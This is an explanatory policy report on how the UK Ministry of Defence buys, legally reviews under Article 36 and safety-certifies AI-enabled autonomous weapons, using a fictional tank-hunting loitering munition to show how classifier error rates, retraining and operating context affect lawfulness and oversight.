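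The next day, the group also began sorting purchases by type, into three segments. UK Defence Journal reports the segments and their targets from a written answer by Luke Pollard. Major platforms, such as tanks and frigates, should reach a first contract in two years instead of six. Modular upgrades, such as new sensors, should take one year instead of three. "Rapid commercial exploitation", which includes uncrewed systems, should run in three-month cycles.

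The loitering munition could fit into more than one of these segments because it is both a weapon and a small drone. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Segmentation shake-up* puts weapons systems in the one-year segment and off-the-shelf drones in the three-month one. The MOD also considers the supplier and the level of risk, so officials could choose the slower route, but only if they decided that the munition's ability to choose targets mattered more than its resemblance to a commercial product.

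The most detailed study of how these reforms apply to AI is Di Cooke's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. It contrasts the three-month lane with an earlier average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. This comparison overstates the change, because the old average includes warships and the new target covers products already on sale. Three months may still be realistic for simple purchases. The MOD's Commercial X team, which specialises in digital products, took an average of 50 days to award a contract in 2025/26, according to a summary of Pocklington's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence* (2026).

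All these targets measure the time taken to sign a contract. Soldiers would still have to wait for the weapon to pass its legal review and safety certification. But once the MOD has signed, it has less power to demand better test evidence or rights to the supplier's data, so a rushed contract can cause problems even if later checks are thorough.

### Urgent purchases for operations

The MOD has long had a separate route for buying equipment that troops need for a current or imminent operation. It called these purchases urgent operational requirements during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and later urgent capability requirements. The Treasury usually paid for them from its reserve, so they did not compete with long-term projects for money. The RAF acquired its first armed Reaper drones this way in 2007, for Afghanistan, and flew them for well over a decade.

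More recently, the MOD bought the Archer, a Swedish artillery gun, within two months of receiving the Army's requirement for an interim replacement for its AS-90 guns. The MOD attributes the speed to "novel commercial, safety and support routes" and to close work with Sweden and industry.

An artillery gun works in much the same way wherever the Army takes it, but a classifier may not. If the Army urgently bought loitering munitions whose classifiers were trained on pictures of tanks in a desert, they might perform well there but badly among the barns and farm machinery of eastern Europe. The MOD can easily end up using equipment bought for one war in another, as it did with the Reapers. It would be sensible for approval of an urgent purchase to lapse at the end of the operation, unless someone had tested the weapon for its next use.

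### What Britain plans to spend on autonomy

*The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, puts spending on autonomous systems at more than £5 billion over the four financial years to 2029/30, a little under 2% of the £298 billion the Ministry of Defence expects to spend on defence in that period. The projects with listed prices add up to about £4.8 billion, and a few others have no price.

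Much of this money will not buy weapons. The next stage of a programme to find sea mines accounts for £1.1 billion, and the Army's new surveillance drones for £310 million. The projects that clearly involve weapons include:

- £400 million for cheap, expendable autonomous systems and weapons for the Army, the Commando Force and special forces
- £300 million to start a programme of autonomous jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters
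- £220 million for Project NYX, which should deliver up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030 to work alongside Apache helicopters
- at least £210 million for long-range attack drones that destroy themselves when they hit the target

The largest item, at least £1.3 billion for a "hybrid" fleet, includes uncrewed ships that carry missiles. These figures do not show how much Britain will spend on weapons that select their own targets, because a one-way attack drone may simply fly to coordinates a person has entered, and an autonomous jet may navigate by itself but wait for a pilot's permission to fire.

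A separate table of spending on new technology lists £3.6 billion for "AI and autonomy" and £1.05 billion for "uncrewed systems". The total of £4.65 billion is less than the headline figure. The Ministry of Defence announced another £5 billion in 2025, but that sum also covered laser weapons (*Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*). The ministry describes the figures in its 2026 plan as indicative, so it can still delay or cancel any of these projects.

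### Cheap weapons and high thresholds

Financial limits work well as a safeguard when the most dangerous weapons are also the most expensive, as warships and fighter jets are. Autonomy weakens the link between danger and price. At an invented price of £20,000 each, ten thousand loitering munitions would cost £200 million. Even if storage, training and software tripled that to £600 million, the total would be below the £1 billion at which the Treasury must approve equipment. The four weapons projects listed above are also below £1 billion, although their published figures cover only four years and the Treasury counts a programme's whole-life cost.

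An upgrade could be even cheaper. If the Army already owned a remotely operated drone, new software might let the drone find and attack vehicles by itself. The upgrade might cost a few million pounds and could look like routine maintenance on paper.

The MOD's approvals committee can send a cheap but contentious project to ministers, and the MOD's AI policy has its own approvals, based on risk rather than price. The MOD also requires a risk and complexity assessment for every programme above £10 million. These are real safeguards, but referral to ministers relies on an official recognising that a cheap purchase is contentious. The MOD is also giving officials lower down more power to approve spending, in order to move faster. It could avoid relying on an official's judgement by sending ministers every proposal to buy a weapon that can select its own targets, whatever the price.

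### Approving a model that will change

An approval covers the weapon as it was when the MOD examined it. If the weapon uses machine learning, the approval can become out of date in two ways. The model may stay the same while conditions change, for example because the enemy starts covering its tanks with scrap-metal sheds. The model's accuracy then falls, which engineers call drift. Or the supplier may retrain the model on new pictures, so that the weapon looks identical but chooses its targets differently.

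CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into its operational life. JSP 936, the MOD's AI policy, requires teams to monitor performance and to renew their assurance whenever someone modifies a model, but CSIS objects that standard contracts do not yet oblige suppliers to help with this. Suppliers have little reason to do monitoring that nobody has paid for, though CSIS gives no example of a British purchase that has failed for this reason.

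The financial rules do not help much either. A programme goes back to the Treasury if its cost exceeds the limit, but retraining a classifier may cost very little, so the munition could become much more likely to attack farm vehicles without anyone having to reopen the business case.

CSIS wants contracts to include protected money for monitoring and retraining, and to state in advance what should prompt a decision to retrain, such as falling accuracy or incident reports from operators. A named person would be responsible for that decision. For routine retraining, CSIS suggests the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), the senior person in each defence organisation who oversees its compliance with AI policy. This would fill a gap, because an SRO's job may end when the programme does, while retraining can continue for as long as the weapon is in service.

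Another of its proposals is riskier for weapons. CSIS argues that full requalification after every update would be too slow, a concern the European Defence Agency also raised in 2025. CSIS recommends a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for use in the same conditions, and a full review for material changes, such as a new design or operating environment. That seems sensible for software that sorts maintenance records, but in the loitering munition even a routine update changes the software that selects targets. Retraining on new pictures of camouflaged tanks might help it find more tanks, but also make it mistake more tractors under tarpaulins for tanks. The MOD could still use a faster route if it tested every new version against the same large set of civilian vehicles before release and rejected any that did worse than the previous one.

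### Who controls the data and the model?

To retrain a classifier, the MOD needs the training data (the labelled pictures) and usually the model's weights, not just the finished munition. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the software labels an image. The MOD would need much the same material to find out why a munition had attacked a tractor.

The MOD's standard contract conditions, known as DEFCONs, may not give it access to a system's data and models. According to CSIS, officials wrote the conditions on intellectual property and technical data to cover patents, designs and technical documents, without training data or model weights in mind. In JSP 936 the MOD says only that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models. This is only a recommendation, so a project team could sign a contract without securing that access.

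CSIS recommends new standard clauses that give the MOD specified rights over each kind of material. A neutral third party would hold copies of the data and weights, in case the supplier went bankrupt or refused access. Suppliers would have to give notice before withdrawing or changing a service, and to help the MOD move to a competitor. They would also have to disclose which other companies' models and components they had used, and the countries where their computing took place. Small firms might resist some of this, because their data and models may be the most valuable things they own. CSIS accepts that the rights should depend on what the military needs, so the MOD could ask for less from a supplier of office software than from a supplier of targeting systems.

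Suppliers may also try to control how the armed forces use their products. *AI in defence*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a hypothetical case in which the MOD hurriedly buys a tool to sort sensor data. The supplier's terms forbid using it to select targets for lethal force or to guide that force. Over time, soldiers rely on the tool more, another contractor connects it to a second system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The MOD argues that a person made the decision. The supplier replies that its product is now too closely involved in the use of lethal force, and it has a contractual right to suspend the service.

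A company that sells loitering munitions has little basis to object to lethal use, but the company that supplied the general-purpose image model inside them might object. Hogan Lovells adds that procurement law often limits how far the two sides can change a signed contract, so they cannot rely on resolving such a disagreement later. It advises suppliers to use technical controls to enforce the restrictions they care about, because contract wording alone may not be enough.

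A supplier's technical controls could be a threat to the MOD. War on the Rocks reports worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let the United States cut off AI that British forces depend on. A munition that runs its model on board, without a radio link, would be hard to disable in flight. The supplier or its government is more likely to stop the updates, which would leave the Army with a classifier that gets worse as the enemy adapts. Copies of the data and weights would help only if Britain also had the people and computers to use them.

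### Can the buyers judge the evidence?

A supplier might report that its classifier identifies tanks correctly 98% of the time. A good buyer would ask what else the test pictures showed, including how many were of tractors, whether the weather was clear and whether anyone had tried to fool the software. The answers could matter more than the percentage. If a munition using the classifier flies over a district with two tanks and a thousand farm vehicles, mistaking 1% of those vehicles for tanks would produce about ten false targets alongside the two real ones.

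According to CSIS, the House of Commons Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy, and that defence was short of AI specialists. The MOD has begun to respond through Commercial X, which took its first recruits for a specialist training programme in March 2025 and has worked with the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre to develop a course on buying AI. CSIS considers these efforts too small for the number of purchases to come. It recommends basic training for all procurement staff and deeper training for those who handle riskier AI, with temporary help from academics, industry specialists and reservists. It also recommends a shared system for classifying AI products, so that buyers can compare rival offers, and permanent funding for the AI Model Arena, the MOD's new testing platform.

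Asked in October 2025 about testing and accountability requirements for companies that develop military AI, Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, replied for the MOD that JSP 936 requires externally acquired systems to meet the same standards as those developed within the MOD, with the same level of assurance. This is the right rule because it stops a project team from avoiding the policy by hiring a contractor. But it is harder to apply to contractors, because the MOD's own developers can show an assessor their training data and failed tests, while a company may treat both as trade secrets unless its contract says otherwise.

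Pollard also said the MOD would use independent companies to help with assurance. CSIS supports this, and suggests the MOD hire the testers directly so that their pay does not depend on the supplier. Its proposal would build on the civilian certification scheme that the government is developing, with extra requirements for defence. Weapons testers would need secure facilities and access to secret data on enemy vehicles, which few companies outside the defence industry are likely to have.

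## How does the UK check that a new weapon is lawful?

Military lawyers in the MOD review each new conventional weapon against international law, normally three times: when the department commits money to developing the weapon, when it commits to buying it, and before the weapon enters service. The MOD publishes its review method but not the results. The method suits a weapon whose design determines whether it is lawful, such as a shell filled with poison gas. It is harder to apply to the fictional loitering munition, because a classifier that is accurate enough over empty steppe may not be accurate enough over a busy road.

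### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds it, would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies even when the state is only studying or developing the weapon, and it also covers any new "means or method of warfare". Britain signed the Protocol in 1977 but did not ratify it until 28 January 1998, and it took effect for Britain six months later.

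When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the treaty's new rules applied only to conventional weapons. In *Information regarding Article 36 reviews of new weapons*, a 2020 reply to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Defence confirmed that it had not reviewed the UK's nuclear warheads under Article 36.

Article 36 does not set a review procedure or require states to publish anything. Sari and Evans (2026) add in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the article does not stop a state from developing or owning a weapon that fails the review. Other rules forbid using such a weapon, and a few treaties, such as the one on cluster munitions, also forbid possession.

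The Ministry of Defence (MOD) interprets the duty broadly. Its code of practice for teams that buy munitions, *DSA 03-OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019), counts a weapon as "new" if it is a significant modification of an old one or if Britain is acquiring it for the first time, even if other countries' forces already use it. Strictly, the reviews concern wars between states, but as a matter of policy the MOD ordinarily also reviews equipment for other operations abroad, such as fighting an insurgent group.

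### Who reviews a weapon, and on what evidence

The Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) is the fullest public account of the process. There seems to be no later edition, and the web page *UK weapon reviews* (Ministry of Defence) still presents it as the description of British practice.

The reviewers are three serving lawyers, one each from the Navy, Army and Air Force. All are barristers or solicitors with experience of operations. In 2016 they worked at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, an MOD think tank outside the three services' chains of command. A lawyer reviewing an Army weapon therefore did not answer to the generals who wanted it, although the lawyers do advise the department that is buying the weapon. Reorganisations have since moved the team, which Sari and Evans place in "what until recently was Defence Futures". The lawyers normally stay for three years,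 so a ten-year programme will outlast several of their postings.

One lawyer follows the weapon's development and drafts the review. The project team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer then reviews the advice and signs it too. They rely on evidence that other people produce. According to the code of practice, they may ask for:

- a full technical description, including the intended method of use and the types of target
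- trial results showing how accurate the weapon is
- its likely effects on people and property
- failure rates
- its impact on public health and the environment

The lawyers list this material in footnotes, so that a later reader can see what each conclusion rests on.

The three reviews follow the older procurement cycle. The first, at Initial Gate, has little to examine, so the advice is general. For the second, at Main Gate, the lawyers need test data, and the last covers the finished equipment. For urgent purchases, the lawyers can advise orally and write the full review afterwards, but the code requires some review before the equipment enters service. If they decide that an item such as a new radio needs no review, they record this as a "non-review". Under the MOD's newer three-month buying cycle for commercial products, all three reviews of a loitering munition could fall within weeks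 of each other, which would leave little time to question the supplier's data.

Neither document sets out what happens if a review finds a weapon outright unlawful. The project would presumably stop, since no British commander could lawfully use the weapon, but the lawyers have no explicit veto. In one country that SIPRI (2017) surveyed, the chief of defence usually follows the review committee's advice but does not have to, and British practice may be similar.

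A review is more likely to end in approval with limits. In the 2016 account, reviewers can record restrictions on how forces may use a weapon. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, told Parliament in September 2022 that the findings inform each system's instructions and authorities for use, according to Parallel Parliament.

### The five tests

The code of practice lists the tests in this order:

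1. Does a treaty or any other rule of international law specifically prohibit or restrict the weapon? Britain has accepted bans on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, among others.
2. Is it of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering? Bullets designed to explode inside the body would fail, because they make wounds worse without a military benefit that could justify it.
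3. Can forces use it discriminately? A weapon fails if nobody can direct it at a particular military target.
4. Would its users expect it to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment? The damage has to be all three.
5. Are current or possible future trends in IHL likely to affect it? This test warns the MOD about weapons that are lawful today but might not stay lawful throughout their service.

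The loitering munition should pass the second and fourth tests easily, because it carries an ordinary explosive charge. It also passes the first, since no treaty bans autonomous weapons. The fifth is harder to answer, because the UN talks could produce new rules on these weapons. Even the stricter rules that the ICRC wants, though, would probably allow a munition that attacks only tanks. The third test is the most difficult.

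### What the government keeps secret

The public can read how the lawyers review a weapon, but not their conclusions about it. The Ministry of Defence explains that reviews inherently involve classified material about how weapons perform and how forces use them. This is a good reason to withhold a classifier's error rates, because an enemy who knew what confused the software could disguise tanks to fool it.

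It is a weaker reason for not saying which weapons the lawyers have reviewed. The reply about nuclear warheads shows that the MOD can disclose whether a review exists without revealing anything about performance. The campaign group Article 36 describes a case in which this information would have helped. Nick Harvey, then Armed Forces Minister, told MPs that a review had found certain weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions, but it later emerged that no such review had taken place. Harvey apologised for what he called an error made in good faith and ordered officials to carry out a review.

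A public register could name each weapon, give its review dates and say whether the lawyers had attached conditions. MPs could have used one to catch Harvey's mistake immediately.

### One weapon, two places

Autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, as Breeze told the Lords inquiry. The difficulty lies in how forces operate them, but reviewers mainly examine the weapon. The committee that SIPRI describes considers only a weapon's "normal and foreseen use". This works well for a rifle, because the person holding it tells soldiers from civilians. The loitering munition has to make that distinction itself, and how often it makes mistakes depends on what is on the ground below.

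Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of tanks and mislabels 2% of civilian trucks as tanks. The Army launches enough munitions to attack everything the classifier labels as a tank. One area contains 10 tanks and 40 trucks, and another contains 10 tanks and 490 trucks.

| | 10 tanks, 40 trucks | 10 tanks, 490 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks on tanks | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected attacks on trucks | 0.8 | 9.8 |
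| Share of attacks that hit tanks | about 92% | about 49% |

These figures are averages, so a particular mission could turn out better or worse. They assume that the classifier judges each vehicle once, every munition hits the vehicle it dives at, and no other vehicles are present. They also assume that the error rates are the same in both places, which is optimistic because mud, weather or an unfamiliar make of truck could raise them.

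The weapon and its test scores are the same in both columns, but in the second area it hits slightly more trucks than tanks. Even if it found every tank there, the share of its attacks that hit tanks would only rise to just over 50%. To get back to 92%, the supplier would have to cut the mislabelling rate from 2% to about 0.16%, or roughly one truck in 600.

IHL sets no numerical threshold for these judgements. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Even without a threshold, it is hard to imagine a lawyer approving the second attack, but the munition still passes the third test because forces can use it discriminately in the first area.

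Article 36 allows for this problem by requiring a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could find the munition lawful where civilian vehicles are rare and unlawful where they are common. The commander would then have to find out how many trucks were in the area before each launch, as part of planning the attack.

### Does retraining require a new review?

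The MOD has described what triggers a new review in three ways. In 2016, it was "any change" in a system's use or capability. In 2019, the code of practice referred to "significant modifications". In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024), ministers said that a new review would be appropriate if an update made "material changes to the nature" of a weapon or capability. Each version sounds looser than the last, but the documents have different purposes and the MOD may not have meant to relax the requirement.

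The wording matters a good deal for a classifier. Suppose the supplier retrains the munition's software to recognise camouflaged tanks, and the share of trucks it mislabels rises from 2% to 4% as a result. In the area with 490 trucks, the expected number of attacks on trucks doubles to 19.6, and only about a third of all attacks now hit tanks. This change clearly requires a new review under the 2016 wording, but a project manager could argue that it does not under the 2024 wording, because the munition has the same airframe, warhead and purpose.

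The Lords committee had already asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective way of reviewing autonomous weapons that use AI, especially those that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for when a new review is needed. The government replied that reviews are not "review and release" events and that developers should expect an iterative process. It accepted that the process would have to adapt to learning systems. It also described the reviews as part of a wider set of controls that includes testing, operator training, targeting procedures and investigations after an attack. In the same year, the United Kingdom told the UN that governance throughout a weapon's life should cover changes to its context of use and operating environment, as well as to the system itself.

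In principle, the British process covers the whole life of a weapon, even when the software stays the same and the battlefield changes. But the government set no threshold for when a change requires a new review, so a manager with a newly retrained classifier still has to guess whether to call a lawyer. The MOD could settle this by requiring a new review whenever a version mislabels more civilian vehicles than the one the lawyers last reviewed. It could also require one when there are plans to use the weapon among many more civilian vehicles.

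If a munition learned during its missions, the software that chooses its targets would change after the lawyers had examined it. The simplest solution is to freeze the model before deployment and consider whether each later version needs another review.

### How much testing is enough?

A lawyer can learn a lot from a few dozen trial firings of an ordinary missile, which show how close it lands to the aim point. A classifier's results depend much more on the examples in the test. Sari and Evans warn that an enemy can exploit the way the software recognises patterns, and that even its designers may be unable to explain a particular result.

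The Ministry of Defence says in its code of practice that a legal review should not generally need information beyond what a project collects anyway. That is sensible for a howitzer, but the review of a tank-hunting munition may need more. The team developing it will naturally spend most of its effort checking that it finds tanks, while the lawyer also needs to know how it responds to trucks, buses and tractors.

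Tests can require many examples. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* independent examples produces no errors, testers can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the munition mislabels fewer than 2% of trucks, they would need to test it on 150 trucks without a mistake. To show that the rate is below 0.16%, which would make the second area as safe as the first, they would need more than 1,800. Because the examples must be independent, a thousand pictures of the same truck would provide little more evidence than one picture.

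Driving 1,800 different trucks across a firing range would be impractical, so most of the evidence would have to come from stored images or simulation. The lawyers can ask the MOD's scientists whether such evidence is realistic. The published guidance gives no figure for an acceptable error rate or for the number of tests.

### Is targeting software a "means or method" of warfare?

The munition's classifier is part of a weapon, so the review covers it. It is less obvious whether Article 36 applies to a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve.

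In both 2016 and 2019 the MOD said that software for processing target data needs a legal review, as do gunsights and laser designators. Sari and Evans take a narrower view of what the law itself requires. If software nominates targets and other weapons attack them with no further decision in between, they think one could reasonably call the software a method of attack. If it only informs a commander's decision, they think it is neither a means nor a method, and so may fall outside Article 36 as lawyers have traditionally understood it.

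Sari and Evans cite a broad definition of "means" from the Australian government's 2024 guide to these reviews. It includes weapons and the related equipment, materials and delivery mechanisms that a weapon needs to work as intended. That would cover a targeting sensor built into a missile, but it might not cover a program that recommends targets to a staff officer, because the missile works in the same way whoever chose the target. The British list covers such a program more clearly because it identifies the software by its function.

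But this breadth is a matter of policy, and if Sari and Evans are right about the law, the MOD could narrow it without breaking the treaty. The phrase "target data" also has limits. Sari and Evans give an example from a set of ethics cards that the MOD's defence laboratory helped to develop, in which a commander orders an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system. The system's data or analysis about civilian movements turns out to be wrong, and civilians die. A program that only predicted where civilians would be might never process data about a target.

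The MOD's advisers have raised a similar concern. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a presentation by Alex Blanchard of SIPRI, who said that such software can mistake a civilian for a military operator, but that harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard therefore wanted attention on whether users can challenge or disregard the output. Panel members added that AI used well before the targeting stage can have an "invisible" influence on later decisions, and suggested tracking which systems had informed which actions.

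There will be plenty of this software to review, because ministers have committed £1.8 billion to a Digital Targeting Web that links sensors, decision-makers and weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), a written answer from July. If lawyers review each program in the web separately, they may miss errors that pass from one to the next. It would be better to review the programs together, and to reopen the review when someone replaces a component that affects which targets the commander sees.

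### Weapons from allies and companies

Britain must carry out its own review of a weapon even if an ally has already done one, mainly because countries have accepted different treaties. The United States, for example, has not joined the convention on cluster munitions, so its lawyers could clear a weapon that British forces are banned from using. Britain can still use an ally's test data, and its reviewing lawyers keep in close contact with their allied counterparts, partly through exchange posts.

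Article 36 binds states, so a company that develops a weapon with its own money has no duty to review it. Sari and Evans describe the German company Helsing, which used venture capital to develop a strike drone, the HX-2, and a decision-support platform called Altra. British forces are now testing some of its drones and software. If the MOD bought the HX-2, it would have to review the drone, but by then Helsing would have made most of the important design choices.

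If the lawyers then found a serious problem, the MOD would have to pay for a redesign, restrict the weapon's use or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect more pressure to interpret the law generously when more money is at stake. They give no British case of this happening, but the incentive is easy to see, especially in wartime.

General-purpose AI models could make the evidence even harder to obtain. In a June letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's leaders promised to help Britain gain access to the most advanced American models. They also planned to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Such tests would give the lawyers better information than suppliers' marketing material, but they could not replace a review, because a model's general score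 does not show how many trucks it would attack in a particular district.

### Much on ethics, little on law

Sari and Evans mainly object that the MOD has published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but very little on the law. By their count, the law and ethics section of JSP 936, the department's AI policy, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones. The policy's passages on AI assurance do not cover legal matters. Its second part, a handbook for practitioners, still had no published section on legal governance in May 2026.

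*The UK's AI Principles*, a discussion tool made with the MOD's defence laboratory, has only one line on Article 36, though it does tell project teams that uses involving physical force need "heightened legal scrutiny". Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that when an MP asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, Luke Pollard replied that Britain would always comply with IHL and the relevant regulatory framework. He did not explain how a company could design a weapon that complies.

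JSP 936 also tells companies to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans object that a company's lawyers can advise on the company's obligations but cannot decide what IHL requires of Britain. Most British AI firms are small and have no IHL specialist, and their investors want them to move quickly.

Sari and Evans therefore ask fairly little of industry. Companies should design military systems with the law in mind from the start, and the systems should give operators the information they need to check an output, such as how uncertain the data is. They ask much more of the MOD, which should work out what particular kinds of system must do to comply with the law, turn that into performance requirements, and explain these to companies early. If encouragement does not work, they think the department should make legal compliance in design compulsory. They suggest the reviewing lawyers as the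 natural contact for industry, but the team has no mandate to deal with companies other than existing suppliers, and its capacity is "already stretched".

The number of paragraphs is a crude measure of legal care, and some of the work happens out of public view. Sari and Evans acknowledge that the reviewing lawyers try to advise before formal reviews begin, that the Army's AI centre brings in legal advisers early, and that the MOD is revising its manual on the law of armed conflict to cover AI. Publishing precise standards is also risky because the law depends so much on context that a company could meet the standards and still produce a weapon that was unlawful in many places. But companies cannot design weapons to meet guidance they have not seen. The June letter included a promise to develop the MOD's "legal and ethical framework" for AI, but no date.

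### Conditions, shared tests and enough lawyers

Since the munition's lawfulness depends on its surroundings, a review would be most useful if it produced a condition that a commander can apply. With the error rates in the example, at least 90% of attacks will hit tanks as long as there are no more than about five trucks for every tank. A reviewer could write that ratio into the operating instructions, along with a limit on how old the reconnaissance may be. These limits would be harder to write than a vague instruction to avoid populated areas, but they would leave much less room for argument. In the country that SIPRI describes, a committee that finds some uses of a weapon unlawful recommends doctrine and training to prevent them.

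Countries could also share more of the review work. In 2015 Britain hosted what the Ministry of Defence calls the first international forum on weapon reviews, with fourteen states as the main participants, and in 2024 the government said it was still sharing lessons with partners. Allies that plan to fight in the same places could build a shared library of test images of the trucks, buses and farm machinery found there. Each country could then reach its own legal conclusion using better evidence than it could collect alone.

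Repeated reviews would need more staff. If the MOD had 20 weapons with learned classifiers and retrained each of them four times a year, reviewing every version would mean 80 reviews a year. Each review needs two signatures, so each lawyer in a team of three would have to sign about one a week, in addition to reviews of new weapons. The MOD could recruit more lawyers or reserve full reviews for versions whose error rates had worsened or whose intended surroundings had changed.

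## Who certifies that a weapon is safe, and can learning software be certified?

The official responsible for a new munition, known as the accountable person, declares that it meets the MOD's safety regulations. If the munition is hazardous enough, a board acting for the MOD's ordnance regulator must also certify it. The MOD can certify a weapon with learned software, provided the software does not change and the project states the conditions in which it works. The evidence will be weaker than for ordinary software, because engineers cannot trace a decision such as "that is a tank" back to an instruction that somebody wrote.

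### A regulator inside the department

The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) promises the ministry's internal safety regulator "operational independence" and enough resources to do its work. Its Director General, a senior military officer, can take a concern directly to the Defence Secretary if the ministry is not dealing with it. The authority's powers also cover British defence activities overseas.

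The Defence Safety Authority has eight specialist regulators. The ordnance regulator covers munitions and explosives, and the Military Aviation Authority covers military flying. The fictional loitering munition is both a bomb and a small aircraft, so it might fall under both. The Defence Safety Authority's Director General ultimately answers to the minister whose department wants the weapon, so neither regulator is independent in the way a court is.

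### How a crash produced named duty holders

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The MOD already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near hot pipes. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the loss for the government, found that the people preparing the safety case had treated the work largely as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Years of cuts and reorganisation had also blurred responsibility for keeping aircraft airworthy.

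The MOD accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009). The accepted recommendations included an independent aviation regulator, a new approach to safety cases and a new system of duty holders. Military aviation now has three levels of duty holder, from an officer close to the flying up to the head of the service. A duty holder who cannot make a risk tolerable must refer it upwards.

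Naming people as duty holders did not immediately settle who was responsible for what. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA external audit panel report annex* records that in 2011/12 the regulator was still clarifying how responsibilities were divided between duty holders and the organisations that support them. But the reform did make it much harder for everyone to assume that somebody else was managing the risk.

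A duty holder also needs evidence to judge whether a weapon is safe. An officer responsible for Army trials of the loitering munition can inspect the launcher and check the crew's training, but has to rely on the safety case to predict what the classifier will do.

### From safety case to certificate

The Ministry of Defence's *DSA 02.OME Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Regulations* (2026) requires the accountable person to maintain a safety case from the outline business case onwards. Independent specialists evaluate the technical evidence, and a separate panel reviews the safety submissions.

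The project also sends the ordnance regulator a plan for meeting up to nine essential requirements, which cover explosives, fuzes, software, resistance to heat and radio signals, and similar matters. Once the regulator has agreed the plan and the project has carried it out, the accountable person signs a declaration of compliance. For munitions above a hazard threshold, the certification board then examines the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate. The Ministry of Defence's *Certification of Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives (OME)* (2026) lists the factors the regulator considers, including possible injuries, damage to facilities and the novelty of the explosive.

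The listed factors do not include whether the weapon chooses its own target. If officials considered only accidents in storage, transport and launch, they might place a small munition with a familiar explosive below the threshold. The accountable person's own declaration would then be enough.

The Ministry of Defence has no immediate plans to apply this process to munitions already in service, unless there is a major change to their configuration, role or environment. An update that let a remotely operated drone pick its own targets ought to count as a major change. But the change must also have an "appreciable effect" on ordnance safety, and a project manager could argue that the update left the explosive as safe as before.

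A project that cannot comply can apply for a temporary waiver. The relevant duty holders must accept the risk before the regulator grants one, and the regulator does not vouch for the weapon's safety by granting it. A munition could therefore enter service without full compliance, but there should be a record of who accepted the risk.

### Does the regime protect a farmer in a war zone?

The regime clearly protects soldiers who handle a munition and people who live near a depot or firing range. The Ministry of Defence (2024) expects duty holders to protect everyone the ministry owes a duty of care under common law or statute, including members of the public its activities could affect.

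It is less clear whether this includes a foreign farmer whose tractor the loitering munition mistakes for a tank. The regulations on acquiring munitions neither name foreign civilians in combat nor expressly exclude them, but some of the wording is broad enough to include the farmer. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to understand the risks to "third parties" and to deal with hazards from a munition's behaviour, including those that depend on the operational context.

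Other Ministry of Defence (MOD) guidance suggests a narrower reading. *OME Design Requirements* (2024) describes the MOD's legal and moral responsibilities to employees and others its activities could affect. But it lists exemptions from corporate manslaughter law for operations in which British forces face attack, and for preparing and directly supporting those operations. Where safety law overseas falls short of the UK's, the MOD promises to apply UK standards only so far as is reasonably practicable.

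The most plausible reading is that the regime mainly covers personnel and the public, and leaves mistaken attacks to legal review and military command. A munition that veers off course into a village looks like a safety failure, whereas one that flies correctly but hits a tractor looks more like a targeting error, even if it kills the farmer.

If mistaken attacks on civilians count as a safety hazard, the project would have to keep reducing the chance of hitting tractors until further measures were grossly disproportionate. In the example scale in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), one death among people not involved in an activity is "catastrophic", the same rating as several deaths among those who are. The MOD considers lost military capability when judging whether a measure is disproportionate, so a supplier could still argue against a stricter classifier that missed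 too many tanks, but it would have to do so in writing. The MOD could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the regulations stating that mistaken attacks on civilians are a safety hazard.

### Tracing a requirement down to the code

Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for a whole system, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers its software and programmable hardware. Together they require suppliers to identify how the software could contribute to an accident, set safety requirements to control that risk, and show that the finished product meets them.

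Suppose the munition must not arm itself within 200 metres of its crew. Engineers turn this into a requirement for the flight software, which must keep the warhead's arming switch open until the munition has travelled that far. They then write more detailed requirements that specify, for example, which sensor measures the distance, how often the software reads it and what happens if the sensor fails. Programmers write code for each requirement, and testers check it. A reviewer can trace the 200-metre rule to the code that enforces it, or trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it.

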